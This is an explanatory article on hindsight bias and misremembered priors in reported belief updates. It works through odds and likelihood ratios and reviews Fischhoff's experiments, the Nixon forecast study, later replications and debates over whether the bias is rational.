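# Hindsight bias and misremembered priors in self-reported belief updates

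## What a reported belief update is and how a wrong memory distorts it

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome seemed beforehand, once people know that it happened. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers that feature it. In their example, a voter thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama won in November, the same voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%.

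People often report how far a piece of evidence changed their mind, with remarks like "that result moved me a lot" or "I expected this". Each remark compares what the speaker thinks now with what they thought earlier, and unless somebody wrote the earlier opinion down, it has to come from memory. An error in that memory makes the reported change wrong too. Suppose a voter thought an election result was 60% likely but, after it happens, remembers having thought it was 80% likely. The voter will say that the result moved them by 20 percentage points, when it actually moved them by 40.

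### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so the posterior after Monday's news is the prior for Tuesday's.

Odds are more convenient than probabilities for working out how far evidence should move someone's belief. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4, and a probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one converts them back to a probability.

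Evidence then acts by multiplication, according to Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a medical test comes out positive for 90% of the people who have a disease and 15% of the people who don't, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/15, or 6. For a patient who had a 20% chance of the disease before the test, a positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a 60% chance.

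In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl (1973) attacked the meetings at which psychiatric staff discuss a patient, complaining among other things that people there forget how priors and evidence combine. A moderately strong symptom leaves a very improbable diagnosis improbable, and adds little to one that was already nearly certain. The positive test above would raise one patient's probability from 1% to about 6%, and another's from 95% to about 99%. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of the strength of evidence, because the same test result adds 40 points for a patient at 20% but only about 5 and 4 points for these two patients.

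Meehl also complained, though not in these terms, about colleagues who cited facts with a likelihood ratio of 1. For example, doing badly at school despite a high IQ is more common among people with a sociopathic personality. But if all the diagnoses still under discussion are associated with doing badly at school, that fact doesn't help to choose between them.

### Two priors and two updates

A person who reports a belief update may have two different priors. The recorded prior is the probability they wrote down before the evidence arrived, and the recalled prior is the probability they later say they held then. The actual update is the change from the recorded prior to their present probability. The reported update is the change they claim or, if they state only their starting probability, the change from the recalled prior to their present probability.

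Take a forecaster who recorded 20% for some hypothesis. Evidence comes in. The forecaster now says 60%, and recalls having said 45%.

| | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prior | 20% | 0.25 |
| Recalled prior | 45% | 0.82 |
| Present probability | 60% | 1.5 |

The actual update multiplied the odds by 1.5/0.25, so the actual likelihood ratio is 6. The reported one is 1.5/0.82, or about 1.8. Three independent pieces of evidence of the reported strength would together be about as strong as one piece of the actual strength, since 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 6.

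Suppose a listener also starts at 20%, has not seen the evidence, and trusts the forecaster's judgement of it. The listener hears that the evidence multiplies the odds by about 1.8, applies that to odds of 0.25, and reaches about 31%. With the actual ratio, the listener would have reached 60%. The forecaster was honest, and the whole gap comes from misremembering the prior as 45%.

Adopting the forecaster's 60% is sometimes sensible, but that figure combines this evidence with everything else the forecaster believes. A listener with different background knowledge may want only what the evidence adds. A listener who starts at 5% should move to 24% using the actual ratio, but will reach only about 9% using the reported one.

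The factor of 6 measures how much the forecaster's opinion changed, which may differ from how much the evidence justified changing it. A forecaster who overreacted still made an actual update of that size.

Other evidence may also have arrived in the same interval. If the forecaster recorded 20% in January and the result in question came out in June, the factor of 6 reflects all the news from those five months. Earlier developments may have already raised the forecast to 45% by the end of May. In that case the recollection is accurate, the record is out of date, and the June result multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Earlier news could also have lowered the forecast. If it had halved the odds by the end of May, the June result must have multiplied them by 12 to bring the forecast to 60%. A gap between the recorded and the recalled prior is therefore good evidence of a memory error only when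 the record dates from shortly before the evidence, or when little else happened in between.

### Errors in both directions

When someone says "I expected this" but had recorded a low prior, the statement hides a real update. Hindsight bias produces errors of this kind. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist whose experiments founded the field, writes that the bias arises when people do not realise how extensively an event has changed their view of the world. He counts this as a form of overconfidence, because people who underrate what they have just learned also underrate how much they still have to learn. In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) worry that people who think they knew it all along may find nothing wrong with their earlier analysis and so see no reason to change it. This is plausible, but they also noted that surprisingly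 little research had tested it directly.

Someone who says "This changed my mind" can also err the other way, by claiming an update that the record does not show. Suppose a forecaster recorded 50%, now says 60%, and remembers starting as a sceptic at 30%. The reported likelihood ratio is 3.5, but the actual one is 1.5. A listener at 20% who accepts the claim would move to 47%, when the actual ratio justifies only 27%. Hindsight bias does not explain this error, because it would make the remembered starting point too close to the end point, and here it is too far away.

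Speakers often give no numbers. "That moved me a lot" might describe a change from 20% to 60% or from 50% to 60%, so a listener cannot tell whether the remark overstates the change, understates it or describes it accurately.

### Questions that have resolved and questions still open

Hindsight bias in the strict sense requires a known outcome, such as the result of the 2008 election, because knowing the outcome is what distorts the memory. Many of the questions on which people report updates are still open, such as when a technology will arrive. The question in the worked example is open too, since the forecaster is only at 60%, so only the forecaster's present opinion could make them remember a prior of 20% as 45%. Psychologists call this consistency bias, the tendency to remember one's earlier opinion as closer to one's present opinion than it was. Like hindsight bias, it usually shrinks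 the reported update, but it shifts the memory towards what the person now thinks, whether or not they turn out to be right.

The same piece of evidence can resolve one question and bear on another that remains open. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040, and a 30% chance that a certain test reactor will hit its target this year. The reactor then hits its target, which resolves the second question but leaves the first open. Hindsight bias may lead the forecaster to remember the reactor's success as having been 80% likely.

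The two memories are connected, because the more strongly somebody expected a result, the less it can raise their other probabilities. By the rules of probability, a hypothesis's updated probability cannot exceed its prior divided by the prior probability of the evidence. A forecaster who gave the reactor a 30% chance could go from 20% to as much as 67% on the 2040 question without breaking this rule. One who gave it an 80% chance could go no higher than 25%. So a forecaster who remembers the test result as less surprising than it was will also have trouble seeing why it should have mattered much for 2040, even if they remember the 20% correctly.

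### What counts as hindsight bias, and how psychologists measure it

It is reasonable to learn from an outcome. The present probability should change when the evidence comes in, but the recalled prior should stay the same. Roese and Vohs illustrate the difference with a malpractice case. A tumour is unmistakable on a recent X-ray, and a doctor treating the patient today should use that X-ray. The error comes when a second doctor testifies that the first should have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray, which looks fine to the unaided eye.

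Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components, each with a tag line:

- Distorted memory ("I said it would happen") is a mistake about one's own earlier judgement.
- Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, that the event was bound to come about.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about oneself, that one could have seen the event coming.

Distorted memory, a sense that the outcome was inevitable, and a belief that it was foreseeable can occur separately. Blank and colleagues cite a study of Leipzig's Olympic candidacy in which people saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that the beliefs still influence one another, so that someone who is sure they knew the result will tend to think it had to happen, but they call the evidence for this layered account sparse. The distinction matters for reported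 updates because a recorded prior can reveal only distorted memory. A person can correctly remember giving an event a 20% chance and still insist that it was bound to happen.

Researchers use two main experimental designs. In the memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their prediction. In the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome say what they would have predicted without knowing it, and researchers compare their answers with the predictions of people who did not know it.

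Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, illustrate the memory and hypothetical designs with the number of keys on a piano. In the memory design, a participant guesses 50, learns that the answer is 88, and later recalls having guessed 80. In the hypothetical design, a participant learns the answer at the start and says she would have guessed 80, although people who don't know the answer guess about 50. These experiments usually include control questions, whose answers participants never learn. Participants recall their guesses on these questions more accurately, and their errors fall both towards and away from the answer. Researchers use this comparison to distinguish hindsight bias from ordinary forgetting, which makes a recalled prior unreliable but doesn't shift it towards the answer.

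The memory design more closely matches the forecaster who recorded 20% and recalls 45%. But the hypothetical design may be the better model of everyday claims, because most people who say that something changed their mind never put a number on their opinion beforehand. When asked where they started, they have to work out what they would have said.

### Where the idea came from

Historians noticed the problem before psychologists measured it. Georges Florovsky argued that looking back itself inclines people towards determinism, because past events seem to follow a regular pattern with an inner necessity. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Fischhoff had this argument in mind when he coined the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. In *Hindsight bias*, an account of his early work, Fischhoff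 also names Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) as a strong influence. Wohlstetter studied how people came to blame the navy commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals of the Japanese attack that had been buried in noise beforehand.

The direct inspiration was Meehl's paper, which Fischhoff read as a graduate student. In a passage that Bernstein and colleagues quote, Fischhoff later described Meehl as complaining about clinicians' "exaggerated feeling of having known all along" how cases would turn out. Meehl himself wrote of an "ad hoc fallacy," in which clinicians who have seen the evidence easily make up a plausible explanation of why the patient is the way he is. He doubted that urging clinicians to avoid it would cure this, since everybody officially knew about it already. He proposed instead withholding some of the best information at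 case conferences, such as personality test results, until the participants had committed to predictions about it.

Meehl did something similar in his own practice. He always recorded his impressions from the interview before looking at a patient's scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. He reasoned that the scores could influence his impression, but his impression could not change the scores. This in effect gave him a record of his prior.

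Fischhoff saw the same habit in the way people talk about political events and set out to show it by experiment. He describes his contribution as devising tasks that separate the bias from what people genuinely learn by finding out what happened. In his 1975 experiments, people who had read that an event ended in a certain way gave that ending a higher probability than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of those particular experiments and two failures.

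## Experiments in which people told the outcome estimate what they would have predicted

The hypothetical design goes back to three experiments that Fischhoff ran on students in Israel for his doctorate and published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in Quality and Safety in Health Care in 2003). All three used the same four passages of about 150 words each. Fischhoff wanted events that students could reason about without knowing how they ended. One passage, from a history book, described the war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had been raiding northern Bengal. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients, Mrs Dewar and George.

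### True and false endings

Each passage came with four possible endings. The war could end in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. In the first experiment, Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. The Before group read only the passage. The four After groups read the same passage with an added sentence that stated as fact that one of the endings had happened, with a different ending for each group. The British actually won, so three of the four After groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending "in the light of the information appearing in the passage".

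By using false endings, Fischhoff showed that students found an ending more likely simply because they had read that it happened. The table below gives the average probabilities from one set of students, with 20 in each group. The last column gives the ratio of the odds for each pair of probabilities.

| Ending | Before group | After group that read this ending | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
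| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

Fischhoff gave the accounts of the war and the riot to two sets of students each and the therapy cases to one, which made 24 comparisons. The After group's probability was higher in all 24, and 22 of the differences were individually statistically significant. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was 23.4 points, for the British victory, so that example is not typical.

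Only 2.1% of the After students gave the ending they had read a probability of 100%. Most thought the facts in the passage could have led to a different ending.

The Before students knew the war was long over, so strictly speaking they were not predicting anything. Fischhoff reports that in five other experiments people gave the same probabilities whether he described the possible outcomes as past or future events.

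He also converted the averages into likelihood ratios, shown in the last column above. Across the 24 comparisons, these ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, with a mean of 1.96. He described this as roughly doubling the perceived likelihood, but strictly speaking it doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 10% to 18% and one of 40% to 57%. The ratio also measures only part of the news's effect. The added sentence made students who believed it certain of the ending, and the ratio measures how much it also raised the probability that they thought the rest of the passage supported.

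Less likely endings had larger ratios. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because the Before average is used to calculate both the prior odds and the ratio. If 20 Before students happened to give an ending too low a probability, that would lower its prior odds and raise its ratio.

### Which facts seemed to matter

The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who read that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 in the Before group. This makes sense because hard lessons help to explain an eventual victory but not a defeat.

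Other differences are harder to explain. The Before group gave the small number of Gurkhas a relevance of 6.00, but students who read of a British victory gave it only 4.44, although a small enemy force is an obvious reason for winning. Fischhoff's statistical test supports the claim that the ratings depended on the ending, but not the stronger claim that students always gave more weight to the facts that fitted it. Still, the result is a reason for caution when somebody defends a claim to have expected an outcome by listing the signs that pointed to it, because those signs may have come to look important only afterwards.

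### Proper learning, and why the second experiment is stronger evidence

As Fischhoff himself pointed out, the first experiment does not by itself prove that anybody made a mistake. Suppose a judge knows of four earlier struggles indistinguishable from this one, of which the Gurkhas won two, and so starts at 50%. On hearing that the Gurkhas won this one too, the judge can properly raise the estimate, to 60% if the judge simply counts victories. The news could also properly change the judge's view of which facts matter, for example by showing how badly the British suffered from the climate. There is no such count for a war that happened only once, so nobody can say what probability the passage supported.

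In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave eighty students in an introductory statistics class all four passages, each with an ending, and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". This new instruction meant they should set aside anything the war's outcome had taught them about colonial armies. The right answer was what they would have said without knowing the outcome, and the Before groups from the first experiment provide an estimate of this.

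The instruction made little difference. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the students gave the ending they were told had occurred a higher probability than the Before group had. The average gap was 9.2 points, against 10.8 in the first experiment, and Fischhoff could not statistically distinguish the two. In the case of Mrs Dewar's therapy, students who did not know the real ending gave it 34.4%, while students who knew it and were trying to set it aside gave it 52.8%. Learning the ending would have moved a typical student in the first group by about 66 points, but the estimates of the students who already knew it imply an update of only 47.

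The Gurkha passage showed almost no effect this time. Its four gaps averaged about 1 point, against about 12 for the other passages. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 21.7% chance, less than any other group did, including the Before group. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. The comparison was also less well controlled than in the first experiment, because he did not randomly assign students to the Before groups and the new class, and some of the Before students came from a different university.

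The third experiment had its own comparison group. Ninety-four students, only some of whom had read an ending, guessed how students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed a higher probability for it than those who had not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. The gap for the Gurkha passage was about 9 points, which supports Fischhoff's guess that its failure in the second experiment was bad luck.

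Students who had not read an ending estimated the real Before groups' answers to within 3.5 points on average, so the task was quite feasible. In Fischhoff's data, people who knew the outcome overestimated other people's priors nearly as much as their own. Somebody who says that a result surprised no one is in roughly the same position, because they are also estimating other people's priors after learning the outcome.

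### Can the higher number be rational?

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden gives two independent reasons why hindsight bias can often be rational. He defines it as becoming more confident that the earlier evidence supported a hypothesis after learning that the hypothesis is true.

An outsider rarely has all the evidence that the people involved had. A juror who hears about a train derailment has read some briefing papers, but a long-time railway employee had seen the track. If evidence points towards the truth more often than not, the derailment suggests that the evidence the juror lacks pointed towards a derailment.

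Hedden's other reason applies even when the outsider has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what evidence supports. In his example, someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst has no idea which is right and so estimates 50%. When an exposed person turns out to have the cancer, the analyst should become 99.9% confident in the version that gave the high number, so their estimate of what the data supported all along should rise from 50% to about 99.8%.

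This is a good argument about what the data supported, but it does not show that the analyst would have said 99.8%. The analyst said 50%, so 99.8% would be wrong as a recalled prior.

Hedden extends the argument to beliefs, arguing that people's confidence usually follows their evidence at least roughly. A student who is unsure what a reader who didn't know the outcome would predict from the Gurkha passage might then treat the British victory as a clue. This could excuse some of the gap in the second and third experiments, especially as most of the endings were false. A student who trusts a false ending will reasonably overestimate how strongly the passage supported it.

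The four true endings offer a partial check, and the gaps for them were just as large, about 10 points in the second experiment and 9 in the third. But the Before groups had given those endings only about 25% on average, which is what guessing among four endings would produce. A student who assumed that the passages pointed towards the true ending would have been wrong about these passages, though not through any serious error in reasoning. It is unclear how much of the effect this assumption explains. Hedden calls his defence partial, since people may shift further than the outcome warrants or shift to protect their self-esteem.

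A similar dispute arose over the essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, which defends people who misremember their earlier probabilities in the direction of the outcome. The essay treats the earlier probability as a fixed quantity that people have to estimate, and new information can change that estimate. One reader objected that replacing the old estimate with the current one is about as far from rational as one can get.

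Someone who has forgotten a number has to estimate it, and the outcome may be a useful clue. But if people used the clue correctly, and the outcomes they heard about were true, their estimates would be right on average across many outcomes. A consistent error in one direction means they are giving the clue too much weight.

Learning can improve people's new estimates while making their memory of old ones less accurate. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a follow-up to work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), describes their finding that people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning the true values for the objects they had judged, and also after learning the values of other objects of the same kind. The same people got better at estimating new objects.

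### Unable to ignore the outcome, or unwilling

Fischhoff concluded that students either did not notice the effect of the ending or could not undo it. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, propose that many people don't want to ignore what they know. In their first two studies, most participants said they wanted to use the information they were supposed to disregard. In another study, the information affected only the people who wanted to use it. The researchers also ran a mock trial with illegally obtained evidence, described in Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know*. The more fully they explained why the evidence was inadmissible, the more likely the mock jurors were to disregard it.

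If this is right, some students in the second experiment may have given their best current judgement of the passage because they saw no good reason to give a worse one. Their answers would still be wrong as reports of their priors, but a better explanation of the question might correct this. A warning about hindsight bias probably would not, since Fischhoff, looking back over fifty years of research, writes that such warnings have no discernible effect.

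Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, tested whether people can return to an ignorant point of view. Ninety students judged short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. Students who saw the actual outcome on the page and were told to disregard it gave it an average probability of 58.9%, compared with 49.8% among those who did not know it. The researchers then showed the first group the same scenario again without the outcome. Their average fell to 49.2%, although they still knew what had happened.

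Salmen and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing an outcome does not prevent unbiased judgements. The result is suggestive, but the average estimate from people who had not been told the outcome happened to be almost exactly 50%. With two possible outcomes, people who were told the outcome would also answer 50% if they had no idea what they would have thought and chose the midpoint. Scenarios that uninformed readers put at 20% or 80% would make a better test. The students also could not reliably tell which of their judgements the outcome had influenced, which fits poorly with the idea that they were using it on purpose.

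### Replications

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and called it a very close replication. They found a clear effect (average d = 0.60), meaning that people who knew an outcome rated it, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more likely than people who did not.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study Of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Fischhoff's experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was small (d = 0.12). They conclude that the original experiment replicates poorly.

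FORRT also lists a second failure, by Pinto (2024), but this is probably an earlier form of the same study. The sentence FORRT quotes from Pinto matches Seda and colleagues' report of their null result almost word for word, and both projects looked at depressive symptoms. Pinto and Seda also appear to be the same person. FORRT lists a co-author of Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), *Inaction Inertia Effect*, as Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto, and the journal's page lists Leonardo Seda. So there is more likely one failure than two, alongside the one success.

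Low statistical power probably doesn't explain the Brazilian result. If the 431 people were split evenly into five groups, each group had about 86 people, and a comparison between two groups would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time. If each person read only one of the four passages, each group would have about 22 people per passage. A comparison on a single passage would then detect that effect only about half the time, but the pooled analysis would still have most of its power.

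Seda and colleagues report a pooled estimate of 0.12 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. Such intervals should be roughly symmetrical around the estimate, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The correct estimate could be 0.22, in which case the study found a small hindsight effect after all, or the correct lower limit could be −0.13, which would make the result compatible with no effect. In both cases the upper limit is well below 0.60, so the two replications disagree about the size of the effect.

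The remaining possible explanations are the materials and the participants. Fischhoff's second experiment produced gaps of about 1 point on one passage and 12 on the others, so the choice and translation of passages could matter a good deal, although his third experiment suggests that some of that variation was noise. Seda and colleagues found no link between hindsight bias and participants' depressive symptoms or sociodemographic variables, but an overall effect this small leaves little for such variables to explain. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same passages to both populations.

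Salmen and colleagues used different scenarios and found a d of 0.36, which falls between the results of the two replications. Together, the studies make it likely that the effect in this design is real, but its size is uncertain, so Fischhoff's 9 points should not be used as a standard correction for recalled priors.

### No participant had a recorded prior

In his three experiments, Fischhoff compared different groups of students and never had the same student give a probability both before and after learning an ending. He could therefore estimate how far off a group was, but not how far off any one student was. In the first experiment, slightly over 70% of the After students gave the ending they had read a higher probability than the Before average. Some Before students were also above that average without reading any ending, so a student who says "I would have given the British 57%" may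 be right.

This design cannot detect misremembering, because the students had no earlier answer to remember. Detecting it requires the memory design, which Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used to study forecasts of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union.

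## Experiments that compare recalled forecasts with the recorded ones

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, were the first to ask people to recall forecasts they had actually made. They had the original numbers on record, so they could measure the error in each person's memory.

### Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union

On 20 February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, students in two classes at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave a probability from 0% to 100% to each of fifteen possible outcomes of the trip. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and the United States setting up a permanent mission in Peking without granting diplomatic recognition. A second list covered fifteen possible outcomes of Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May, such as a joint space programme and the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to him. Some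 of the Jerusalem students also gave probabilities for this list in February, and a statistics class in Beer Sheba did so in late May.

The researchers had not told the students that there would be a second session. Between two weeks and eight months later, the students received the same list again and had to fill in the probabilities they had given before. Anyone who could not remember a number was to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The researchers had changed the order of the items so that a student who remembered giving 0% to the last three could not simply repeat the pattern.

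For each item, a final questionnaire let students answer that it had happened and the press had reported it, that it had happened without publicity, that it had not happened, or that they did not know. Fischhoff and Beyth scored each memory against what that student believed had happened. This choice was lucky, because students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers. About 8% of the answers were that something had happened without publicity.

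An answer fitted the hypothesis if the student recalled too high a probability for an event they thought had happened, or too low a probability for one they thought had not. The researchers ignored answers that matched the original forecast and those that could not have shifted in the predicted direction, such as when the original forecast was 100% for an event that happened. They then counted the students who had more answers that fitted the hypothesis than answers that went against it. If memory errors were random, this would be about half the students.

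| Trip | Forecast | Recall | Recalled mostly too high, for events thought to have happened | Recalled mostly too low, for events thought not to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 February | 5 March | 71% | 65% |
| Soviet Union | 23 May | 6 June | 64% | 62% |
| China | 20 February | 11 June | 81% | 41% |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | 11 June | 86% | 38% |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | mid-October | 85% | 71% |

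The two rows with a June 11 recall come from the same 41 psychology students, who forecast both trips. The study had 116 participants if these students are counted once. About three-quarters of the participants mostly recalled too high a probability for events they thought had happened, far more than chance would produce. Only 57% mostly recalled too low a probability for events they thought had not happened, which was not significantly different from half.

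Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this asymmetry. One of their explanations is that people pay less attention to things that fail to happen. Another is that observers had expected the trips to achieve more than they did, so students may have remembered being surprised by what did not happen.

They also point out that Nixon might have cancelled. Suppose a student gave the Moscow trip a 70% chance of going ahead and thought a space agreement would be 50% likely if it did. The student's forecast for the agreement in February should then have been 35%. A student who later forgot the doubt about the trip would recall 50%, whether or not the agreement came about. This could explain why the psychology students recalled too high a probability even for many events that didn't happen. But they did so almost as often for the China visit, and they had made those forecasts on the eve of the visit,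 when there was little doubt that it would go ahead. And the students who recalled their Moscow forecasts in October erred in the other direction, although they had made them on the same day in February.

The bias for events that happened was more common after a longer delay. Fischhoff and Beyth found it in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after a delay they give as three to six months, although the dates they list show that the longest gap was nearly eight months. This is weak evidence that the bias grows with time, because the difference is borderline statistically significant, the 84% figure includes the psychology students twice, and the longer delays involved mostly different classes.

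### How far the recalled numbers moved

Counting students shows which way memories erred but not how far. To measure the distance, Fischhoff and Beyth took each probability that students had recorded and found the median probability that they later recalled. They did this separately for events that students thought had and had not happened, and fitted a straight line to each set of medians. With x as the recorded probability in per cent, the lines are:

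- for events thought to have happened, recalled probability = 54 + 0.37x
- for events thought not to have happened, recalled probability = 7 + 0.63x

For a recorded forecast of 20%, the line for events that happened gives a recalled forecast of about 61% (54 + 7.4). The line for events that did not happen gives about 20% (7 + 12.6), which matches the recorded forecast.

| Recorded | Recalled if the event happened | Recalled if it did not |
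|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 7% |
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |
| 100% | 91% | 70% |

Someone who recorded a forecast of 20% for an event that then happened updated by 80 percentage points. If they recall their forecast as 61%, they will report an update of only 39 points. They will also underrate how much the event should change their other probabilities.

These lines are a rough guide, because each is based on 21 medians, some of which came from five or fewer judgements. The data are probably thinnest for events that happened despite a low recorded probability, because such events are rare. The 61% comes from that end of the line. A line through medians also doesn't show how widely individual students varied.

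We also can't use the line in reverse to infer that a person who recalls 61% must have recorded 20%, because many of the students who recalled about 60% may well have recorded about 60%.

Part of the jump from 20% to 61% probably wasn't caused by learning the outcome. The students were fairly good forecasters, so the events that happened were mostly ones they had thought likely. If a student gave 20% to an event that most classmates would have put at 60%, some of that gap will have come from a passing mood or a careless answer, and the student would probably have given a higher number if asked again before the trip. The study couldn't measure this drift because it had no control questions.

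The count of students is better evidence of hindsight bias, because drift of this kind should lower about as many recalled forecasts as it raises. The line still usefully describes how far off a recalled number can be, whatever the cause.

### Surprises that disappeared

Fischhoff and Beyth also checked how well calibrated the students' original forecasts were, to judge how surprised the students should have been. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the events given a 10% chance happen. The students' forecasts mostly came close to this standard, but they underestimated the chances of unlikely events. The students later thought that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance.

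The recalled forecasts contained almost no such surprises. Very few of the events that students remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened, as far as they knew.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers sorted about 1,900 original forecasts into twelve bands of roughly equal size, so 10% of a band is only about sixteen forecasts. Some of those may also concern events that students believed had happened in secret. But the contrast between the recorded and recalled forecasts doesn't depend on the students' beliefs about what had happened, because those were the same in both comparisons.

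Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that losing these surprises could stop people from learning. In their example, a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having given it 50%. The forecaster decides to prepare better for anything that looks 50% likely, but remains just as unprepared for the next event that looks 30% likely, like the one that surprised them. The researchers present this as speculation, since they did not test whether the students' later forecasts suffered.

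### Missing students and mixed instructions

Only 53% of the students who had made forecasts attended the second session. If students with a poor memory for the course were also more likely to miss this session, those who attended would be an unrepresentative sample. The October group, 23 absentees who answered by post, showed the bias at least as often as the students who attended, which is some evidence against this problem. But the group includes only the absentees who replied, so it may be unrepresentative too.

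The instructions are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. Students who had forgotten a number were told to work out what they would have said, so the answers mix memories with reconstructions, and nobody can tell which are which. Researchers later developed methods for separating the two. The distinction often makes little difference to a listener, since someone who says "I was at about 60%" rarely says whether they remember the figure or have just worked it out.

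Having made a forecast did not seem to protect people much from hindsight bias. Another 64 students had missed the first session and made no forecasts. They estimated what they would have said, and the researchers compared their answers with the other students' median forecasts. About two-thirds of them gave probabilities that were too high for most of the events they thought had happened, compared with about three-quarters of the students who had made forecasts. The comparison is crude, because a student's own forecast might have been far from the median. But it suggests that writing down a probability helps mainly if the person rereads it later.

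### Memory experiments with facts and everyday events

Later researchers often used general-knowledge questions, which don't require waiting for the answer. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe two early examples. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff, people chose whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China and said how confident they were. After learning that the answer was Persia, they remembered having been more confident in it than they had been. In a 1988 study by Hell and colleagues, people who learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remembered their estimates of its height as closer to 300 metres than they had been.

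Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, used the memory design to see whether some people are reliably more biased than others. French students picked the odd one out from sets of four words and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Later in the session they learned which answers were right and tried to recall their ratings. They tended to recall being more confident in right answers, and less confident in wrong ones, than they had reported.

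The average shift was only about a third of a scale point per question, but the effect was large by the usual statistical standard (d = 0.93 among 157 students and 0.73 among 102 others). The values of d are high because Berthet divided the average shift by how much the shift varied between students, which was not much. These values can't be compared directly with the d of 0.60 from the close replication of Fischhoff's second experiment, which was calculated by dividing by how much people's answers varied.

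Berthet's results also count against giving each person their own correction. A student's errors on some questions did not predict their errors on others well. The internal consistency of the scores, which would be 1 for a perfectly reliable test, was 0.45 with ten questions and 0.62 with fifteen. Some students had negative scores, meaning their memories had moved away from the outcome. A forecaster who does badly on a short test of hindsight bias may therefore not remember their own priors any worse than one who does well.

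Hindsight bias seems to vary with age. Bernstein and colleagues report that preschool children and elderly people are more prone to it than younger adults. In their meta-analysis *Age differences in hindsight bias*, Groß and Pachur found that older adults remember their original judgements less well, so they have to reconstruct them more often. They also found that the correct answer biases older adults' reconstructions more.

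Most of that evidence comes from numerical estimates. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, tested whether the age difference also appears with events from daily life. They recruited 46 younger adults (average age 22) and 45 older adults (average age 73). Participants listened to sixteen short scenarios, such as a dentist's appointment or baking a birthday cake, and imagined themselves in each. They marked how they expected each one to turn out on a scale from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Ten to fifteen minutes later, they heard each scenario again with a good or bad ending and tried to recall their expectation.

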